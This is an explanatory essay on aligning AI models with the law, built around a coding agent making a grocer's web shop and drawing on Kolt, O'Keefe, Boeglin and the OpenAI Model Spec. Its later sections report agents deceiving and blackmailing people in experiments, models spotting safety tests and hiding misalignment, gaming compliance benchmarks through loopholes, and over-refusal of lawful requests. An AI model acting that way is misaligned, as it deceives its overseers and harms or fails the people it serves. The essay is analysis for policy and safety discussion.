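Google's Gemini caused a dispute in early 2024 when its image generator, tuned to show a diverse range of people, depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such incidents make people suspect a company of building its politics into its products. Boeglin expects users to accept a refusal more readily if it rests on law. If models had to follow the law, developers could also offer models with a wider variety of values, because the law would already rule out many of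 the worst uses.

The company still decides which areas of law its model follows, how the model interprets them and how certain the model must be that an action is lawful. Two companies could both advertise law-following models even if one model followed only the law on serious crimes and the other also followed consumer law. Kolt and colleagues want developers to disclose these choices. Without disclosure, a company's decision about whether to apply a statute does not share the statute's public legitimacy.

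Law is also more detailed than most developers' principles. A principle such as "uphold fairness" gives a model little help in deciding whether an order button may read "Confirm", while EU law and court decisions answer the question. Boeglin argues that lawyers agree about legality more often than people agree about ethics, pointing out that US appeals courts uphold more than 90% of the federal trial court decisions they review. This is weak evidence of agreement, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge.

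When existing rules don't settle a new case, lawyers compare it with earlier ones and ask what the relevant rule was meant to achieve. Kolt and colleagues suggest that models could interpret their developers' instructions in the same way. For example, if a model is instructed to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts, it could look at similar cases and consider the purpose of the instruction.

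Judges and agencies also often have to give reasons, which allows other people to check their decisions. A coding agent could explain that it left the box empty because EU law requires active consent. A lawyer could verify the rule, but not whether it was the agent's real reason. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often fail to reveal why a model produced an output.

Legislatures and courts revise the law as society changes, so developers don't have to decide alone when their principles need an update. Developers still have to update the model when the law changes, and lawmakers often react slowly to new technology. If AI systems start to draft laws and decide cases, the revisions may also lose some legitimacy, because AI would be writing the rules that govern AI. Kolt and colleagues suggest that humans keep making important legal decisions.

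Companies may also have commercial reasons to align models with the law. They already want to avoid liability, so Boeglin thinks one effort could serve both compliance and alignment. It is unknown whether legal alignment would make models less capable, but Kolt and colleagues think it could make them more valuable in fields such as health care and finance, where customers need assurance that a system follows the law.

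### The rules a human in its place would face

Because AI systems have no legal duties of their own, Kolt and colleagues propose holding them to the rules that would apply if they were human. Two American laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a similar test when they refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

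The human comparison works well for the photographs in Copyright-Bench. A web designer who copies a protected photograph without permission infringes copyright, even if a client ordered the page. The comparison works less well for the marketing box, because data protection law mainly binds the business that collects the data. A freelance designer who ticks the box for a client but never handles customer data usually doesn't break that law. A model with only the designer's duties could usually tick the box without breaking it either.

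The test for artifacts should be whether the client could lawfully publish them. A good human designer would care about this anyway, because clients expect reasonable skill and an unlawful sign-up page is poor work. Boeglin's coach is more useful here than an umpire, because a designer with a proper sense of duty to the client would point out the problem before publication, while an umpire would penalise the grocer afterwards.

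Some laws also assume human limits. A person who looks up a competitor's prices once a week does little harm, but thousands of agents doing so every minute could overload the competitor's website. Lawmakers also write some rules without expecting full enforcement. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, most people accept a driver speeding in a medical emergency, but a self-driving car built to obey every traffic law would not speed.

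Other rules depend on a person's state of mind, and it is unclear what intent means for a model. This matters for fraud but hardly at all for most of the grocer's page. For example, whether the order button has the right words doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

### Why law is only a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Law covers only part of what people value, and plenty of harmful conduct is legal. For example, the Munich grocer's business is too small for the European Accessibility Act, so a model that followed only that Act would not need to label the email field, even though a blind customer would be unable to use it without a label.

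Boeglin answers that AI systems will mostly act for somebody, who can make the ethical choices that the law leaves open. This works for decisions that mainly affect the client, such as the colour of the page, but it doesn't protect the client's blind customer, who has no say in the design. A better reply, from Kolt and colleagues, is that developers can combine legal alignment with other aims. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that law need not be the only limit on a model, and that models may reason about morality.

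It is more debatable whether obeying the law is always necessary. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that breaking it can be excusable or even admirable, as in an emergency or some acts of civil disobedience. If so, ethical conduct can't always require obedience. Obedience makes more sense as a strong default, and people, rather than the model, should define the exceptions as far as possible.

### Unjust laws

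Kolt and colleagues write that a properly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder to decide, such as a tax law that burdens a minority with too little political power to change it. A model that picks which laws to obey would gain a dangerous amount of discretion, and people could no longer rely on the law applying equally to everyone. One possible compromise is to let international human rights override domestic law that violates them.

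Boeglin argues that if a law is flawed, people should reform it for everyone instead of giving AI different rules. That is a good argument when a democracy has an unfair zoning law, but it is much weaker under a dictatorship, where people can't vote the law out and the appeal to democratic legitimacy doesn't apply. Boeglin also admits that adapting models to each country's law could make them absorb official discrimination.

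If an official asks a model to build a website registration form that excludes an ethnic minority, as local law allows, the model can decline because the law doesn't require it to build the form. But if a journalist asks for a news site to publish reports that the government has banned, obeying the law means refusing to help, and the refusal does the harm. A rule against assisting with unjust laws would solve the first case but not the second, which needs an explicit exception for basic freedoms.

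### Vague standards

A rule against misleading customers leaves a model to decide what counts as misleading. Kolt and colleagues point out that all rules written in ordinary language have this problem, including the principles that AI companies write. Law at least has courts to settle disagreements over meaning.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways a model could decide what the law requires when no court has ruled. It could rely on its own reading, but then it might act on an eccentric conclusion. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which keeps human judges in charge of interpretation. US federal judges do something similar when they must predict how a state's highest court would interpret that state's law.

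Predicting court outcomes has limits too. Some questions, especially about government power, will probably never reach a court. The model would also have to ignore the wrong reasons for expecting to win, such as a chance to bribe the judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon.

Most shop pages raise simpler questions. If the grocer has 40 boxes in stock, a model can confidently predict that a court would find "Only 3 boxes left" misleading. If 3 boxes remain today and 40 more arrive tomorrow, the prediction is less certain, but the model can avoid the question by adding "more tomorrow".

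If many models followed court rulings closely, a single judge could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law for AI agents to panels of judges chosen at random from across the United States. The concern also applies to artifacts, since one mistaken ruling about order buttons could quickly spread to thousands of new shops.

### Loopholes

A capable model could follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, it might provide a cancellation button but make the customer click through ten special offers before the cancellation takes effect. Kolt and colleagues warn of "deceptive legal alignment", in which training a model to do well on compliance tests teaches it to break the law in ways the tests don't detect.

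They add that human lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients all the time. That is true, but a lawyer does it for one client at a time, while a popular coding agent could exploit the same loophole in every shop it builds.

The legal profession's limits on clever arguments might be adapted for models. For example, lawyers may not make frivolous claims, and judges should avoid interpretations that lead to absurd results. Testers can also look for abuses that the standard benchmarks omit, and legislators could use models to find loopholes before anyone exploits them.

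Kolt and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, which is to give models something like the attitude of people who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished such people from those who merely want to avoid punishment. This attitude would help most where a breach is hard to detect, but testers would also find it hardest to check whether a model has the attitude in those cases.

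These problems will get harder as AI systems become more capable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

### Whether compliance would last

Even a model that passes every legal test might obey only while it believes someone is watching. In experiments, capable agents have deceived and blackmailed people without being told to do harm. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise safety tests and sometimes hide their misalignment. A benchmark could therefore reward models that only appear to follow the law.

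O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that AI agents may break the law even when the developer and the user want them to obey it, because current training methods offer no strong guarantee of obedience. They don't want to rely on penalties after the event, since a deceptive agent's breaches may be hard to detect and legal immunities often protect governments from lawsuits. They propose that agents in high-stakes government roles pass a test of law-following before anyone may use them.

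That reply is incomplete, because a model could behave well in that test too. Other safeguards would have to catch what the test misses. Developers could monitor agents after release, courts could cancel contracts that a henchman obtained by deception, and AI chips could be designed not to run agents without a certificate. But the certificate would have to be reliable, which again depends on testing.

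The objection is weaker for artifacts than for actions, because an unlabelled field fails the same check whether the model left it unlabelled on purpose or by accident. The studies of AI-written pages also don't suggest that models plant breaches strategically, and missing cues are a better explanation for most of the failures. However, someone has to inspect the page for this to help, and the grocer probably won't.

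### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, told models to comply with applicable laws and not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of declining to offer tips for getting away with shoplifting. It also notes that legality may depend on where the developer and the user are.

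In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this rule forbids more than US law does. Explaining how shoplifters operate is generally legal in the United States, and a shopkeeper may need the information to prevent theft.

OpenAI narrowed the rule in February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that models must still comply with applicable laws, but that the rule now concerns illegal activity by the model itself, including illegal content and actions. It is a platform rule, the highest level in OpenAI's chain of command, so it overrides developer and user instructions.

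Publishing the grocer's page with a pre-ticked consent box may be unlawful in Germany, but writing the code for the box generally isn't. A model that writes this code arguably facilitates a breach without producing illegal content, so the 2024 wording covers the case more clearly than the 2025 wording. Other rules in the document may still discourage the model from helping.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) also commits the company to protecting people's privacy in their interactions with AI. That covers the grocer's conversation with the coding agent, but it doesn't clearly extend to customers who only use the finished shop.

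OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the document has three goals, which are to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and keep the company's "license to operate". These are goals for OpenAI, not direct instructions to its models. The third goal gives the company a reason to care about law, but mostly about breaches that could get OpenAI itself into trouble, which one grocer's missing cancellation button is unlikely to do.

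OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. These two values can conflict when a trader asks for an unlawful feature. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests no major change in how OpenAI wants its models to treat the law. Mowshowitz also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

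Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's document as one that explicitly requires legal compliance, and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, as one that incorporates legal principles. The original 2023 constitution took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the revised 2026 version no longer draws on such texts.

The two companies also handle conflicts between principles differently. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. Kolt and colleagues found that Claude's original constitution offered little guidance when its values conflicted, a weakness Anthropic tried to correct in the revised version.

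### When a client asks for something unlawful

Suppose a trader tells a coding agent to build a subscription shop for German customers and hide the cancellation link so that fewer people leave. The agent has four main options:

| Response | What the trader gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build the shop as requested and say nothing | An unlawful shop, possibly without knowing it | Customers cannot easily cancel |
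| Build it as requested, with a warning | An unlawful shop and a chance to correct it | The trader may ignore or miss the warning |
| Build it with a visible cancellation button and explain why | A shop without this breach | The agent may be wrong about the law or the facts |
| Refuse to build the shop | Nothing | The trader loses the lawful parts too |

The third option is usually best. Many traders won't know that German law requires the button, and most of the request is lawful. The agent should explain the change in its final message. It could also suggest a lawful way to keep subscribers, such as placing an honest offer to pause deliveries next to the cancellation button.

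Adding the button without telling the trader would be wrong, because the trader asked for something else and would be misled about what the agent had built. The grocer didn't say in the original request whether the marketing box should be ticked, so the agent can leave it empty with little or no explanation.

If the trader still insists on hiding the link, a law-following agent would decline that part and finish the rest. Warning the client and then building the feature makes more sense when the feature's legality depends on something only the client knows, such as whether they have a licence for a stock photograph.

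The agent should refuse the whole job if its main purpose is unlawful, as with a fake shop that collects card numbers. Refusing more often than that risks turning away legitimate requests, such as one from a business whose plan is lawful where it operates. It also may not protect customers, since a trader can take the same request to a tool with weaker safeguards.

A model also can't treat every possible breach as a reason to stop. Boeglin notes that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, more than anyone could follow perfectly. Boeglin suggests that models focus on serious risks under laws that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce.

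Weighing laws by their likely penalty is sensible when compliance takes a lot of effort, but it could lead a model to neglect the European Accessibility Act, under which regulators had published no fines by late 2026. A model can label an email field with almost no effort, so weak enforcement is a poor reason to leave the label out. The effort of compliance should count as well as the likely penalty.

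### When the law is unsettled

In 2022, O'Keefe proposed a procedure, which Boeglin reproduces, for an AI that may be unsure whether an action is legal. If the action is clearly illegal, the AI doesn't take it. If there is no real doubt that the action is legal, the AI goes ahead. If the action may be illegal, the AI gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information, without slanting it, and asks about the likely legal consequences. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to the person it serves.

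The procedure is practical, but its weighing step counts harm to other people only to the extent that the law might make the grocer pay for it. Suppose an advertising banner of doubtful legality would earn the grocer an extra €800, with a 10% chance of a €5,000 penalty. The expected penalty is €500, so the procedure favours the banner, even if it leads some customers to buy things they don't want. In doubtful cases, the AI would therefore reason much like a henchman. The 2025 article treats the right approach to legal uncertainty as an open question.

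When it's unclear whether an artifact would be legal, the agent can often choose a version that avoids the doubt. For example, if courts haven't decided whether a certain button label is clear enough, the agent can use the wording from the statute. When every version carries some risk, or the safe one would lose the client a lot of business, the agent should explain the choice, including the effect on customers, and let the client decide, after taking advice if enough money is at stake.

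### When a feature is lawful but harmful

The case for refusing a client's request is much weaker when the request is lawful. A model that refuses to produce ordinary marketing because its developer dislikes that marketing is open to the same complaint as Gemini's image generator was. For most lawful features that customers might dislike, such as a pop-up that asks twice for an email address, the model can recommend an alternative and then build what the client wants. Developers may still want firm limits on lawful requests that could cause serious harm.

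The model has more freedom when the client hasn't specified a choice. If the Ohio grocer hasn't asked for the marketing box to be ticked by default, the model can leave it empty, and the grocer can change it later. If the grocer does ask, the model can mention that some customers will resent the emails, but it has no good reason to refuse.

A law's purpose can also guide a model where the law itself doesn't apply. Boeglin suggests looking to legal rules for ethical guidance beyond what they strictly require. The European Accessibility Act exists so that people with disabilities can use everyday services, and it exempts very small service businesses largely to spare them the cost. That reason largely disappears when a coding agent can add a proper label for almost nothing, so the agent should label the Munich grocer's email field even though the Act doesn't require it.
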